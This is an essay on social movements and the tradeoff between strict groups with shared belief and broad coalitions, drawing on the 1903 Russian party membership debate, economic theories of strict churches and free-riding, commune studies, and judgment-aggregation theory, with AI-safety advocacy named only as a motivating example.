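# Strict groups and broad coalitions: the tradeoff between shared belief and numbers in social movements and AI-safety advocacy

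## What makes a group strict or broad

A social movement consists of many people and groups trying, usually over many years, to change some part of society, as in the campaigns against slavery, for the prohibition of alcohol and for women's right to vote. Organisers have to decide whom to admit. They can require every member to accept stated beliefs, which makes it easier to carry out one plan but keeps many people away. Or they can admit people of many beliefs, which brings in numbers but makes it harder to agree on what to do. Revolutionaries argued over this choice long before sociologists studied it. Campaigners on the risks of artificial intelligence face it now. Some have built groups around a single demand, while others are assembling alliances of unions, churches, parents and AI-risk organisations.

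### Movements, organisations, coalitions and communities

Diani (1992), in *The concept of social movement*, compared influential sociologists' definitions of a social movement and found that they largely agree. By these definitions, a movement is a network of informal interactions among individuals, groups and organisations that take part in a political or cultural conflict and share an identity. A movement defined this way has no membership list or officers, so nobody has the power to expel a person from environmentalism, for example.

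A movement organisation is a body inside that network with a name, supporters and a way of making decisions. In a coalition, several of these organisations work together on a common task but keep their own names and leaders. The Green Justice Coalition in the United States, for instance, brings together community, labour and environmental groups to support energy efficiency and new jobs. A community is looser, in that its participants read one another's work, meet and share a concern, but have no admission rule and no committee with the right to decide for everyone.

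How strict a group can be depends on what its leaders control. An organisation's officers can reject applicants and expel members. A coalition's steering committee can refuse to admit a union, but it cannot control what the union's members believe. In a community, people can only argue with a dissenter or avoid him.

An official ideology is a stated set of beliefs that a group requires its members to accept, or at least not to contradict in public. Members may all think alike without an official ideology, as long as agreement isn't a condition of membership. A strict group requires its members to follow an official ideology, to sacrifice time, money, reputation or outside ties, or both. A broad coalition, which some writers call ecumenical, is a community or alliance that admits people or organisations with different and even conflicting beliefs.

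Joint action means many people or groups carrying out one plan, such as a thousand workers stopping work on the same morning. If a thousand people each write to a legislator in their own words, they are acting in the same general direction but not jointly.

The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash made a similar distinction in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966). They called an organisation inclusive if it asks little of newcomers, such as a pledge of general support without specific duties, and gives them little or no instruction in doctrine. Its members can easily belong to other groups. An exclusive organisation puts recruits through a long probation, subjects them to discipline and orders, and affects much of their life outside it. Zald and Ash expected exclusive organisations to split more often, and inclusive ones to join coalitions and merge more readily.

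*Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Garner and Zald, 2012) traces the article to an examination answer that Ash, who later took the name Garner, wrote for a seminar Zald taught in 1963. The class had been discussing the limits of a theory, derived from Max Weber and Robert Michels, that movement organisations tend to become bureaucratic and fall under the control of a few leaders. The students also considered how an organisation might instead vanish, grow, merge, split, turn more radical or develop internal democracy.

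Treating exclusiveness as one bundle of features is convenient for predicting which of these will happen, but it makes it harder to find out whether shared belief helps people act together. An exclusive organisation demands belief, time and obedience at once, and its successes might come from any of them.

### Belief, issues, effort and authority

Other scholars had similarly combined separate features when they ranked movement organisations on one scale from weak to strong. Oliver and Furman (1989) objected that the features that give a national organisation a sound financial base differ from those that get its members to participate actively. Strictness also needs more than one scale, with at least four aspects worth separating.

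Belief is what a member has to accept, which may be nothing, a single demand or an entire doctrine. It is separate from the number of issues a group covers. A group may insist on complete agreement about one narrow subject, while a political party may take positions on fifty subjects and tolerate dissent on most of them. The two interact, because each subject added to a compulsory programme gives somebody a new reason to stay out.

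Effort covers what members have to do or give up, from signing a form or paying dues to risking a job or a prison sentence. Heavy demands also affect free-riding, or enjoying what a group achieves without contributing to it. Authority covers who has the right to make a decision and whether it binds members who opposed it. A leader, an elected committee and a meeting of all members can each bind a group equally tightly, but a member's position is quite different under each.

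A trade union on strike demands much effort and obedience from its members but little shared belief. Members lose wages, and once the union has called the strike, it expects even those who voted against it to stop work. But workers can join without sharing any philosophy. Vladimir Lenin, in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (1904), repeated his earlier advice that unions should admit every worker who understood the need to unite against the employers and the government. He thought that admitting only socialists would narrow the socialists' influence over the masses, and that unions could not achieve their purpose unless they were very broad. A public statement of principle, by contrast, requires its signers to endorse a belief, perhaps a demanding one, but not to do any work or obey anyone afterwards.

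### The membership rule of 1903

Lenin wanted broad unions and a narrow party, and he fought for the narrow party at the Second Congress of the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party in 1903. The party was Marxist and illegal under the tsarist autocracy. The congress had 43 delegates, who held 51 votes between them. The committee that prepared the party's rules could not agree on how the first paragraph should define a member, so the congress considered two versions.

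Lenin's text, in the minutes of the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party, defined a member as someone who accepts the programme and supports the party "by personal participation in one of the party organisations". Julius Martov, his colleague on the party newspaper *Iskra*, wanted to replace participation with regular personal assistance under the direction of a party organisation. Martov's definition allowed people who helped the party to be members even if they belonged to none of its committees or circles, which Lenin's did not.

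Lenin and Martov both required acceptance of the programme. An earlier draft by Martov, which Lenin later printed with hostile comments in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, also required this. The two men also agreed in principle about central authority. Martov told the congress that the party's organisational principle was "not broad autonomy but strict centralisation".

They disagreed about how far the title of member should extend beyond the people the party could direct. Pavel Akselrod, who sided with Martov, gave the example of a professor who considers himself a Social Democrat and says so, but cannot join a secret organisation. Another delegate, Popov, was less concerned about the professor than about the dozens of workers in Petersburg, Nikolayev and Odessa who were handing out literature but could not be members of any organisation. Martov said that "the more widespread the title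 of Party member the better", and that the party should rejoice if every striker and demonstrator could claim it. He thought a conspiratorial organisation made sense only with a broad working-class party around it.

According to the minutes of the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party, Lenin replied in the following session that it was almost impossible in an underground movement to tell those who worked from those who talked. He said the party answered for each of its members, and the Central Committee could not really control anyone outside an organisation. He thought it better for ten people who did the work to go without the title of party member than for one chatterer to have it. Martov thought controlling people outside an organisation was quite practicable, since a committee that gave somebody a task could watch how he performed it.

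Even Martov's "broad" side was proposing a strict group in 1903. The congress rejected Lenin's text by 28 votes to 23 and adopted Martov's by 28 to 22, with one abstention. It then voted 26 to 18 to add a duty to support the party financially. Members of the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party therefore had to accept its programme, contribute money, and regularly give personal assistance under direction. Another rule made the Central Committee's decisions binding on all party organisations.

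Later in the same session, the congress voted separately on how much of the programme members had to accept. Vladimir Akimov, a critic of the centralisers, moved that they need accept only its "basic propositions". He said the rule as it stood would exclude someone who disagreed only with the section on land, and that very few thinking members agreed with every thesis. Martov opposed him, arguing that each member was bound to accept the programme as a whole. Trotsky and Georgi Plekhanov, who had been on opposite sides over participation, also spoke against the amendment, and the congress rejected it. Most of the delegates who wanted looser rules on participation were no more willing than Lenin to relax the requirement on belief.

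Some supporters of Lenin's text hoped that a rule about participation would also keep out people with the wrong beliefs. Plekhanov called it a bulwark against "opportunism", the Marxist term for giving up revolutionary aims in favour of immediate gains. He reasoned that individualist intellectuals were afraid of joining organisations and also tended to be opportunists. Trotsky doubted that a rule could do this. He said opportunists were quite capable of organising, as the French socialists around Jean Jaurès had already done. He added that students' clubs in Russia lasted for years while strikes and migration broke up broad workers' organisations daily, so Lenin's test might let in the students and shut out the workers. The two men were arguing over whether a demand for effort also selects for belief. Neither had evidence beyond his own experience, but if it does, any later comparison of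 strict and broad groups is more complicated.

A delegate using the name Brouckère fit neither camp. Brouckère voted for Lenin's text, reasoning that members unconnected to an organisation could not have real duties, but wanted active members to influence elections to the Central Committee. Brouckère thought the right to influence the party's conduct itself helped unite the party. A group can therefore ask a great deal of its members and still give them control over its leaders.

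Lenin denied that the disagreement over the rule could have split the party on its own, though histories often trace the division into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks to this vote, which his side lost. A bitter quarrel followed over the editorial board of *Iskra*. Lenin removed three Mensheviks from the board, according to History Today's *The Bolshevik-Menshevik Split*.

Three years later the Mensheviks accepted the wording they had defeated. The Marxists Internet Archive notes that the 1906 congress, where they had a slight majority, approved Lenin's definition of a member, and Lenin reported that the vote on the rules was unanimous. Bolshevik Tendency's *The Final Split with the Mensheviks* (2021), a partisan history from the Bolshevik side, attributes the change to the relatively open conditions of the time, when requiring members to join an organisation did not prevent broad recruitment. By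 1908 repression had returned and the party had shrunk to a narrow network of committed revolutionaries. The explanation is plausible despite its partisan source. Joining a committee is a grave risk only where the police forbid it, so the same membership rule can make a group broad or strict depending on the level of repression.

### The tradeoff as an argument

The delegates of 1903 largely took a common programme for granted. The general claim that a movement has to choose between shared belief and numbers needs a fuller argument, which has four steps:

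1. Shared official belief makes joint action easier.
2. Requiring that belief reduces membership.
3. Influence needs both numbers and joint action.
4. So a movement must give up some of one to get more of the other.

The most useful evidence against the first premise would come from comparing groups that demand similar effort and have similar authority over their members, but differ in how much belief they require. If the groups without a creed carried out common plans just as reliably, the reliability of strict groups would not be due to shared belief. The premise would also be doubtful if official doctrines caused so many quarrels that strict groups split more often than they acted.

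The second premise concerns how recruitment changes when a group adds or drops a requirement. Evidence against it would be groups that adopted a creed and then grew faster than similar groups that did not, or groups that dropped a creed and attracted nobody new. Outside conditions would also have to stay roughly constant, which they plainly did not in Russia between 1903 and 1908. The existence of large strict groups does not refute the premise, because those groups might have been even larger without the requirement.

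Victories won without large numbers, or without a common plan, would count against the third premise. A handful of lawyers or expert advisers might change a policy without a mass membership. Or many people acting separately, with no common plan, might change what politicians or companies do. If such cases were common, a movement could choose whichever of the two it needed.

The fourth step also depends on two assumptions that are not in the premises. The first is that shared belief is hard to replace as a source of joint action. People who agree on an act for different reasons would be evidence against this. The second is that a single body has to supply both the numbers and the coordination. Lenin did not assume this, since he wanted a disciplined party surrounded by unions and study circles with much looser requirements. If such arrangements keep both their size and their ability to act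 over time, a movement can be larger and better able to act than any one of its organisations.

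## Why strict groups find it easier to act together

A strict group may find it easy to act together for either of two reasons, and most strict groups have both. Its members may agree on what works, so they need little persuading or supervision. Or it may demand sacrifices that deter most half-hearted people and leave members with less to draw them elsewhere. A party whose members had to accept its programme but had no duties would benefit only from agreement, while a union on strike relies mainly on sacrifice because it doesn't require members to hold particular beliefs.

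### Agreement on what works

Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, worked out what a firm gains and loses when its people share beliefs and values. He wanted to explain why mergers between firms with different cultures go badly, but much of the reasoning applies to any group of people who work together and may disagree about what to do. He concluded that people who agree delegate more, monitor each other less, and coordinate faster. They also put more effort into carrying out decisions, find the work more satisfying, communicate more, and spend less time trying to influence one another. But they experiment less and collect less information.

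An example with invented numbers shows how such results can arise. Suppose a campaign must choose between a march and private talks with officials, and only one will work. The national leader is 80 per cent sure it is the march. She could let a local organiser decide for one town. If he shares her view, he will choose the march, and she puts the chance of success at 80 per cent. If he is equally sure of the talks, he will choose those, and she puts the chance at 20 per cent.

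If she decides herself, from a distance and with little time, she loses the equivalent of ten percentage points, which leaves her with 70 per cent. If a proportion *p* of organisers agree with her, handing the decision to one she doesn't know gives her 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which reaches 70 per cent only when *p* is at least five-sixths. In a group with less agreement than this, she keeps the decision.

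Disagreement also causes her other problems. An organiser who has orders to march, but thinks the march has a one-in-five chance of working, expects an extra hour of preparation to achieve a quarter of what a believer would expect. He will probably put in fewer hours and may quietly spend some of them on the talks, so she has to check on him. He also has a reason to lobby her, pack the committee with allies, or withhold a report that makes the march look promising. An organiser who agreed with her would gain nothing by doing any of this.

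A divided group does have more reason to test its ideas. The leader expects a small trial march to succeed and persuade the organiser, while the organiser expects it to fail and persuade the leader, so both are willing to run it. If both already favoured the march, neither would need to persuade the other. They might skip the trial and find out late that they were wrong, which is one reason uniform groups make mistakes.

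The benefits Van den Steen describes come from agreement on questions that arise during the work, which an official ideology may leave open. The Russian delegates of 1903 shared a Marxist programme but still split over who could be a party member. A short doctrine that settles tactics may therefore make joint action easier than a long one about the goals of history.

A rule against contradicting the doctrine in public can also make members appear to agree when they don't. The leader in the example would then hand decisions to organisers who repeated the doctrine but privately thought it mistaken. Open dissenters would be less of a problem, because she would know to supervise them.

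If the members of two groups agree among themselves but the groups hold different beliefs, merging them leaves less agreement than each group had before and makes delegating harder. This fits Zald and Ash's expectation that exclusive organisations would merge less readily than inclusive ones.

Van den Steen's theory was about firms, which can pay people to carry out decisions they dislike. Volunteer movements usually can't, so agreement may matter more in them than in firms. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but it needs to be tested on actual movements. Even complete agreement doesn't prevent free riding, because members who are all certain that a march will work may still stay home and let others march.

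### The problem of free-riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group often will not organise to pursue a common interest, because each person receives the benefit whether or not they helped to obtain it. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would naturally organise.

Suppose ten thousand tenants want a law that would save each of them $500. One tenant could spend ten hours on the campaign, losing $200 worth of time, and raise the chance of success by one in ten thousand. Her work would be worth $500 to the tenants as a group, which is more than it costs, but only five cents to her. If the tenants consider only their own gain, they all stay home, and the law fails even though every one of them wanted it.

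Small groups suffer less from this because each member receives a larger share of what his own effort produces. Olson thought that large groups needed either compulsion, such as compulsory union membership, or a benefit that only contributors receive, such as cheap insurance for members.

Olson's reasoning doesn't cover everyone, because people march and give money for causes that don't benefit them personally. But it explains how a cause with ten thousand sympathisers can have thirty people at its meetings. It also shows why compulsion and private benefits are awkward remedies for a voluntary group, because somebody has to observe who contributed. A treasurer can see who paid dues, but it is much harder to see who argued for the cause at work or came to the meeting prepared.

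### How a sacrifice can benefit the people who make it

This difficulty is acute in churches, and much of the theory of strict groups comes from the study of religion. Dean Kelley began the modern debate with *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing* (1972). According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he held that strict churches were growing because they offered the more meaningful religious experience that Americans wanted. His publisher chose the title. According to the blog post *Why Evangelical Churches Thrive* (2011), Kelley would have preferred "Why Strict Churches Are Strong", because he thought commitment came from the demands a church makes rather than from conservative doctrine, and that a liberal church could be strict too.

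Kelley's explanation left a puzzle for economists. People normally buy less of something when its price goes up, so economists would expect a church to attract fewer members if it forbids alcohol or prescribes unfashionable clothes without obviously giving anything in return. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) showed how rational members could gain from such rules. Iannaccone treated religion as a club good, meaning something that members produce and enjoy together, and assumed that each member gets more from it when the others take part more fully. For example, singing in a congregation is better when everyone sings than when people mumble. He meant the analysis to cover secular groups too, including communes, fraternities and political parties.

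In Iannaccone's theory, demanding a sacrifice screens out half-hearted applicants, who will not give up much for a group they rarely attend. It also makes outside activities less attractive. A member who can no longer drink has less reason to spend the evening in a bar, and may spend it with the congregation instead. A church can make dress and abstinence conditions of belonging because it can observe them more easily than sincerity in prayer. McBride (2014), summarizing the theory in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, noted that screening works only if the demand is a relatively smaller burden for committed people than for free-riders. If the burden is the same for both relative to what they get from the group, it will drive out as many committed people as free-riders.

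A small example shows when this helps. A group has ten committed members, who each give it eight hours a month, and ten casual members, who each give two, so the average is five hours. Each hour of that average gives a committed member two points of benefit and a casual member one, so membership is worth ten points to the committed and five to the casual. The example leaves out the burden of giving the hours. The group now considers demands of various sizes, and members leave if the burden of a demand is greater than what membership is worth to them.

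| Demand | Cost to a committed member | Cost to a casual member | Who stays | Average hours | Total hours | Net benefit to a committed member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | All twenty | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Light | 1 | 3 | All twenty | 5 | 100 | 9 |
| Medium | 4 | 9 | Ten committed | 8 | 80 | 12 |
| Heavy | 7 | 15 | Ten committed | 8 | 80 | 9 |
| Medium, and members move two hours from outside activities to the group | 4 | 9 | Ten committed | 10 | 100 | 16 |

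The light demand annoys everyone and drives nobody out, so the committed members lose a point and gain nothing. The medium demand drives out the ten casual members, which raises the average from five hours to eight. That rise is worth six points to a committed member, more than the four he loses by meeting the demand. The heavy demand drives out the same ten people but takes more from those who stay, and leaves them worse off than if the group had asked for nothing. A demand that drives out the casual members therefore benefits a committed member only if it takes less than six points from him.

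The result also depends on how many casual members the group started with. If it had started with only two, the average would have been seven hours, and membership would have been worth fourteen points to a committed member. The medium demand would then have reduced that benefit to twelve. A group that is already mostly committed has little to gain from becoming stricter, even through a demand that would help a more mixed group.

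The total hours column matters most for a political movement. A worshipper may care mainly about the enthusiasm of the people around him, but a legislator counting letters cares about how many arrive, and the casual members wrote some of them. Screening raised the average from five hours to eight, but the group lost the twenty hours that casual members used to give. The group gets back to a hundred hours only in the last row, where its members have moved time from other activities. So if a strict movement does as much work as a broad one, the explanation under this theory must include how its demands change what members do, because screening out half-hearted members does not replace the hours they gave.

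### Sacrifice in the laboratory

Iannaccone and other economists tested both effects in an experiment, described in a 2013 Oxford University Press publication. They began with a standard game in which each player has some money and can keep it or contribute it to a group. The experimenters multiply the contributions, so the group is richest if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by keeping their money and sharing in what the others gave.

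The experimenters added a choice between groups that differed in how much players lost on money they kept. In a "high sacrifice" group, every dollar kept paid only fifty-five cents, and nobody received the rest. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups (sorting), and players inside them had less reason to hold money back (substitution). The experimenters concluded that sacrifice could encourage cooperation in both ways, without any special ideology or identity among the players.

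This is the clearest evidence that demands can work without shared belief, since the players were strangers who played for money and had no common creed. The game was rather artificial, though, because the sacrifice reduced the value of not contributing by an exact amount that every player could calculate. A ban on coffee or a rule about dress has a much less precise effect on a member's life outside the group, and members can often find some other private use for their time.

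### What members of strict churches give

Outside the laboratory, Iannaccone's 1994 article *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* and later work by others compared giving across American denominations. According to McBride's summary of the findings, members of strict churches gave more money on average, and their giving was less skewed, meaning the average depended less on a few very large donors. If only the richest or most devout members had given more, the higher average would be little evidence about free-riding, but the lower skew suggests that ordinary members also gave more.

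To illustrate the pattern, McBride tabulated data for 1987 to 1989 from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. He compared 581 members of churches he counted as strict with 560 members of other Protestant and related churches. The strict group gave an average of $839 a year, or 3.4 per cent of income, compared with $473, or 2.2 per cent, for the others.

Giving varied widely among the strict churches. The 79 Latter-day Saints gave 6.2 per cent of their income, and the 33 members of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, gave 5 per cent. The 29 Jehovah's Witnesses gave 2 per cent, less than the 2.2 per cent average for churches that were not strict. Episcopalians, whom McBride counted as liberal, gave 3.5 per cent, though the distribution was very skewed. Without the Latter-day Saints, the average for the strict churches falls to about 2.9 per cent,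 only slightly higher than the average for churches that were not strict.

The comparison also depends on which churches count as strict. Southern Baptists and Missouri Lutherans made up nearly three-quarters of the people in the strict group, but McBride's own ranking of denominations placed them a step lower, among the conservative churches. When these two are separated out, giving averages about 4.9 per cent in the four strictest churches, 2.8 per cent in these two, and 2.2 per cent in the rest. Grouped this way, giving rises with strictness, as Iannaccone's theory predicts.

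However, donations can overstate or understate commitment. Latter-day Saints owe tithes to their church, so a large part of the giving recorded in the survey was itself one of the church's demands. Such a demand can raise donations directly, without screening anyone out or making life outside the church less attractive. Jehovah's Witnesses do a great deal of unpaid door-to-door preaching, which a survey of donations leaves out.

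If the theory is right, strict churches should also be better for their members. In 1988 the same survey asked respondents to grade how well their church met their spiritual needs. On a scale from 0 to 4, members of strict churches gave an average of 3.19 and members of the others 2.82. But the strict sample was small, with 144 people, including two Nazarenes. McBride also called the results only suggestive because people choose their own churches, and those who dislike a strict church leave it instead of staying to give it a low grade. A leader may still be content with that outcome, since under the theory such people are expected to leave.

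### Whether strict churches grow

A group with better-motivated members does not necessarily have more of them, but Kelley thought strictness also produced growth. If he was right, churches would be a serious counterexample to the premise that demanding requirements keep a group small. Conservative Protestant denominations had been gaining ground on the "mainline" ones, the older and generally more liberal churches such as the Methodists and Presbyterians. Kelley's explanation framed the discussion of their growth for three decades, according to Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004), a review of the dispute.

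Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, found a simpler explanation for most of the shift from mainline to conservative churches. They used the General Social Survey to follow Protestants born between 1903 and 1973. Women in conservative denominations had more children and had them earlier, which accounted for 76 per cent of the shift. Conversion from mainline to conservative churches had not changed, so it contributed nothing. But fewer people were leaving conservative churches for mainline ones, which prolonged the mainline decline, and a recent increase in people abandoning religion added a few percentage points to that decline.

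A defender of Kelley could still argue that strictness helps a church keep its members. Fewer departures for mainline churches would be consistent with that, although Hout and colleagues' figures do not establish why people stayed. Strict churches might also encourage larger families. But neither point supports the claim that strictness attracts outsiders, and a political movement needs outsiders. A campaign against a dam or a technology can hardly wait twenty years for its members' children to grow up. The growth of conservative churches therefore gives little reason to expect a strict political group to recruit faster than a broad one. The higher giving in strict churches is a separate finding, and differences in birth rates do not explain it.

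McBride raised a different objection to Iannaccone, that a church that removed all its free-riders would eventually die, because most of its future contributors start out as free-riders. People are rarely committed to a group before they have had some contact with it. They attend while others do most of the work, and in doing so they acquire the knowledge, habits and friendships that make a particular church valuable to them, which economists call religious capital.

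In his simple model of this, everyone lives for two periods, which he called childhood and adulthood, though the "children" may equally be adult newcomers. Each period brings *n* new people, so the church has 2*n* potential members. A member either contributes, at a cost of 1, or does not. The church's value to her is her religious capital *k* multiplied by the church's quality, which rises with the proportion of members who contribute. Newcomers have low capital, *k*₁, and those who attended in their first period have higher capital, *k*₂, in their second.

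Suppose, for simplicity, that quality is *F* times the proportion contributing. One more contributor raises that proportion by 1/2*n*, so a member with capital *k* gains *kF*/2*n* from contributing, at a cost of 1. She contributes if her capital is at least 2*n*/*F*. With twenty people and *F* equal to 10, the threshold is 2. Newcomers with a capital of 1 free-ride and established members with a capital of 3 contribute, and the pattern repeats as each set of newcomers becomes established. If the church turned newcomers away, its services would be better for one period, but afterwards there would be nobody to provide them. The formula also reproduces Olson's point about size. With two hundred people, the threshold rises to 20, and members with a capital of 3 no longer contribute.

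McBride still saw a reason for churches to make demands, because a church without any would fill up with people who never become contributors. A moderate demand deters the people least likely to become committed, but not promising beginners. A very heavy one deters nearly all outsiders, so the group has to rely on its members' children for new members, as the Amish and Hasidic Jews largely do.

The behaviour of successful churches supports him. Nearly eight million Jehovah's Witnesses preached each month, and a similar number of people attended meetings without preaching. In American megachurches, defined as those with at least two thousand people at weekly services, only 46 per cent of those attending took part in the small midweek groups that are supposed to be central to worship. Mormon bishops deliberately direct home visits and other services to members they know contribute little, whereas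 a church that wanted only to punish free-riding would do the reverse.

An extremely strict political organisation cannot rely on a high birth rate to grow, as the Amish do. It has to find people who are already willing to give up a great deal, or give beginners a place to learn the arguments and make friends before anyone asks much of them. The exclusive organisations that Zald and Ash described did this with a long probation for recruits, and Lenin did it with the unions and study circles around his party.

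### Religious and secular communes

Communes are more like political movements than churches are, because some communes had purely secular aims. They also have to solve the free-rider problem every day. Members share what they produce together, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, and a commune that fails to prevent this will soon break up.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the costly signalling theory of religion. According to this theory, members show that they are serious by keeping rituals and taboos that an insincere person would find too burdensome, which lets them trust each other enough to cooperate. Using historical records on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, Sosis and Bressler compared the constraints and rituals each commune imposed on its members with how long it lasted. Religious communes with more of these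 requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements did not predict how long secular communes lasted.

The religious result agrees with Iannaccone, but the correlation could have other explanations. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add rules than one that collapses within two. Founders who were good at organising work may also have been good at imposing discipline, in which case the rules would not have caused the success.

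Later work on modern communes gives less reason to think that religion itself helps communes survive. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) pointed out that earlier conclusions about religion and survival had typically been drawn without controlling for other factors. It controlled for several, using records from the Fellowship for Intentional Community on 454 American communes, and found that population, land ownership and the commune's age had significant direct effects on survival, but religion did not. This doesn't contradict Sosis and Bressler, who studied the effect of demanding rules within religious communes rather than the effect of being religious. But it does suggest that religious communes may last partly because of ordinary advantages, such as owning their land.

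A study of American student fraternities by John Shaver, Richard Sosis and colleagues gives the secular result some support. Some fraternities impose much harsher demands on their members than others, but these differences did not explain differences in trust, according to the abstract that the journalist Hank Nuwer reposted on his site about hazing. The researchers suggested that secular groups lack the repeated rituals, tied to a supernatural ideology, that give such demands their effect in religious groups.

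On that reading, sacrifice needs belief to work. A believer who thinks God requires fasting has no need for a practical reason to fast, but a member of a secular commune who has to give up meat may well ask what the rule is for, and resent it if nobody can tell him. The anthropologist Henrich suggests that sacrifice also helps to spread belief, because newcomers are readier to accept a doctrine from people whose behaviour would make little sense if they didn't hold it themselves. Plekhanov and Trotsky argued in 1903 over whether demanding effort would select people with the right beliefs. If Henrich is right, the demand may also help to produce those beliefs.

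### What the secular result means for political movements

Demands for sacrifice may still help some secular groups. The absence of a relationship among the secular communes in a sample of 83 communes is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if those communes made few demands or all made similar ones. In the laboratory, sacrifice increased cooperation among people with no common religion. Communes may also be a poor guide to substitution, because their members already lived and worked together, so a further rule had little outside activity to displace. Most members of a political group have jobs, friends and free evenings outside it, so a demand has more to compete with.

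A political doctrine might serve some of the functions that religion served in the communes. Revolutionary parties have offered their members a theory of history, martyrs, songs and regular meetings, and their members have accepted heavy sacrifices. But the evidence from the communes and fraternities does not measure how strongly members believed a secular doctrine, so it cannot show whether supernatural belief is necessary or whether any firm and frequently rehearsed belief is enough. A closer test would compare what political organisations demanded of their members with what those organisations won. William Gamson's sample of American protest groups is a better source for this than the communes.

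The kind of sacrifice matters. The demands that Iannaccone set out to explain, such as wearing an odd hat, produce no direct benefit. Political groups mostly ask for things that help the cause, such as dues, evenings of canvassing, or a willingness to be arrested at a blockade. Canvassing reaches voters even if it does nothing to screen members or build trust. A secular movement therefore has a good reason to ask for useful work, as long as it gains more work than it loses from the people it drives away. It has much weaker grounds for imposing hardships simply to bind its members together, because the evidence that this works comes mainly from religious groups.

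## Why broad groups fail to agree on action

A broad group may be unable to agree on a plan even if its members work as hard as those of a strict group. Laziness and bad faith explain part of this, but it can also happen when members vote honestly and reason correctly, because the group has to combine their opinions into one decision.

### A majority for each reason and against the plan

Suppose a coalition of 100 people is considering a campaign for a new safety law. They all agree that they should campaign if and only if the danger is real and the law would reduce it. Forty believe both. Thirty believe the danger is real but think the law wouldn't reduce it. The other thirty think the law would reduce the danger if it were real, but don't believe it is.

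| Members | Is the danger real? | Would the remedy work? | Campaign for the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of the 100 | Yes (70) | Yes (70) | No (60) |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each member's answers are consistent. If the chair bases the decision on the votes on the two reasons, the coalition will run a campaign that 60 of its members oppose. If she counts only the votes on the campaign, the coalition will drop it, and its spokesman will have to explain to reporters why it won't support the remedy when it believes that the danger is real and that the remedy would work.

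Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) called it the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, and argued that it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. In one example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger were serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each doubts a different one of these. Each reason therefore has two-to-one support, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

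The votes can also be months apart. List and Pettit imagined a party whose majority votes in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending. In September, the party has to decide whether to cut other spending. A movement organisation that publishes statements for years builds up commitments in the same way, and the people at later meetings may not have attended the earlier ones.

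### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

Majority voting is only one method of judgment aggregation, which means combining the yes-or-no judgments of members into one judgment of the group. List and Pettit asked whether any other method would do better. They set three conditions that a fair method should meet:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
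- **Anonymity:** it gives no member's judgments special weight.
- **Systematicity:** it treats all propositions alike, so the group's answer on each depends only on which members accept it.

List and Pettit also required the group to be as rational as its members. It must accept either a proposition or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts (deductive closure). They proved that no method of combining members' judgments satisfies all these requirements if a group of two or more people has to judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

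The proof for a group of three starts with one member who accepts both claims, another who accepts only the first, and a third who accepts only the second. Each claim then has two supporters, and so does the statement that the claims are not both true. Because these three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both claims are true, but that implies the first claim, which it has not accepted.

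The theorem shows only that every method meeting the conditions will fail for some combination of opinions, not how often groups get into this trouble. List and Pettit also acknowledged that systematicity is a demanding condition, and described several ways groups escape the problem by giving up one of the conditions.

A strict group gives up universal domain because it restricts what its members may believe. If the coalition of 100 required belief in the danger, the 30 who deny it would have to leave. Of the 70 who remained, all would accept the danger and 40 would accept both the remedy and the campaign. The majority's answers would now be consistent, and the group could act on them. But it would have lost 30 members, and another 30 would still think the campaign useless. The group would need enough authority to make them go along with it, or it would have to require a second belief and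 shrink to 40 people.

A group can escape the dilemma without everyone thinking alike. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting works if the members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as hers. A party whose members differ mainly in how cautious they are might come close to this arrangement, but a coalition of unions, churches and parents is less likely to, since its members may disagree about several unrelated things.

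A group can also give up anonymity by letting a leader decide, or give up systematicity by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. Voting only on the reasons requires members to agree on which questions are the reasons. But someone who is certain that the campaign would be a mistake may treat that as a reason to doubt the remedy.

Finally, the group can leave some questions undecided. If it faces three questions and adopts a position only when more than two-thirds of its members support it, it will never accept both a statement and its negation. Under that rule, the coalition of 100 would endorse the danger and the remedy, with 70 votes each, but take no position on the campaign, because the 60 votes against it fall short of two-thirds. Requiring unanimity would leave even more questions undecided, and List and Pettit thought that in most situations it would put a group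 in "a state of suspended animation".

### The chance of unanimous consent

Coalitions often require unanimity because no partner wants to lend its name to something it rejects. The chance of agreement falls quickly as the coalition grows. If each partner has a 90 per cent chance of consenting to a proposal, and each decides independently, the chance that all *n* partners consent is 0.9ⁿ. Two partners agree 81 per cent of the time, five about 59 per cent, ten about 35 per cent, and twenty about 12 per cent. Ten partners would agree on three such proposals in a row about once in 24 attempts.

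Requiring approval from nine of the ten partners instead of all ten raises the chance of approving a single proposal from 35 to 74 per cent. Requiring only six raises it to above 99 per cent.

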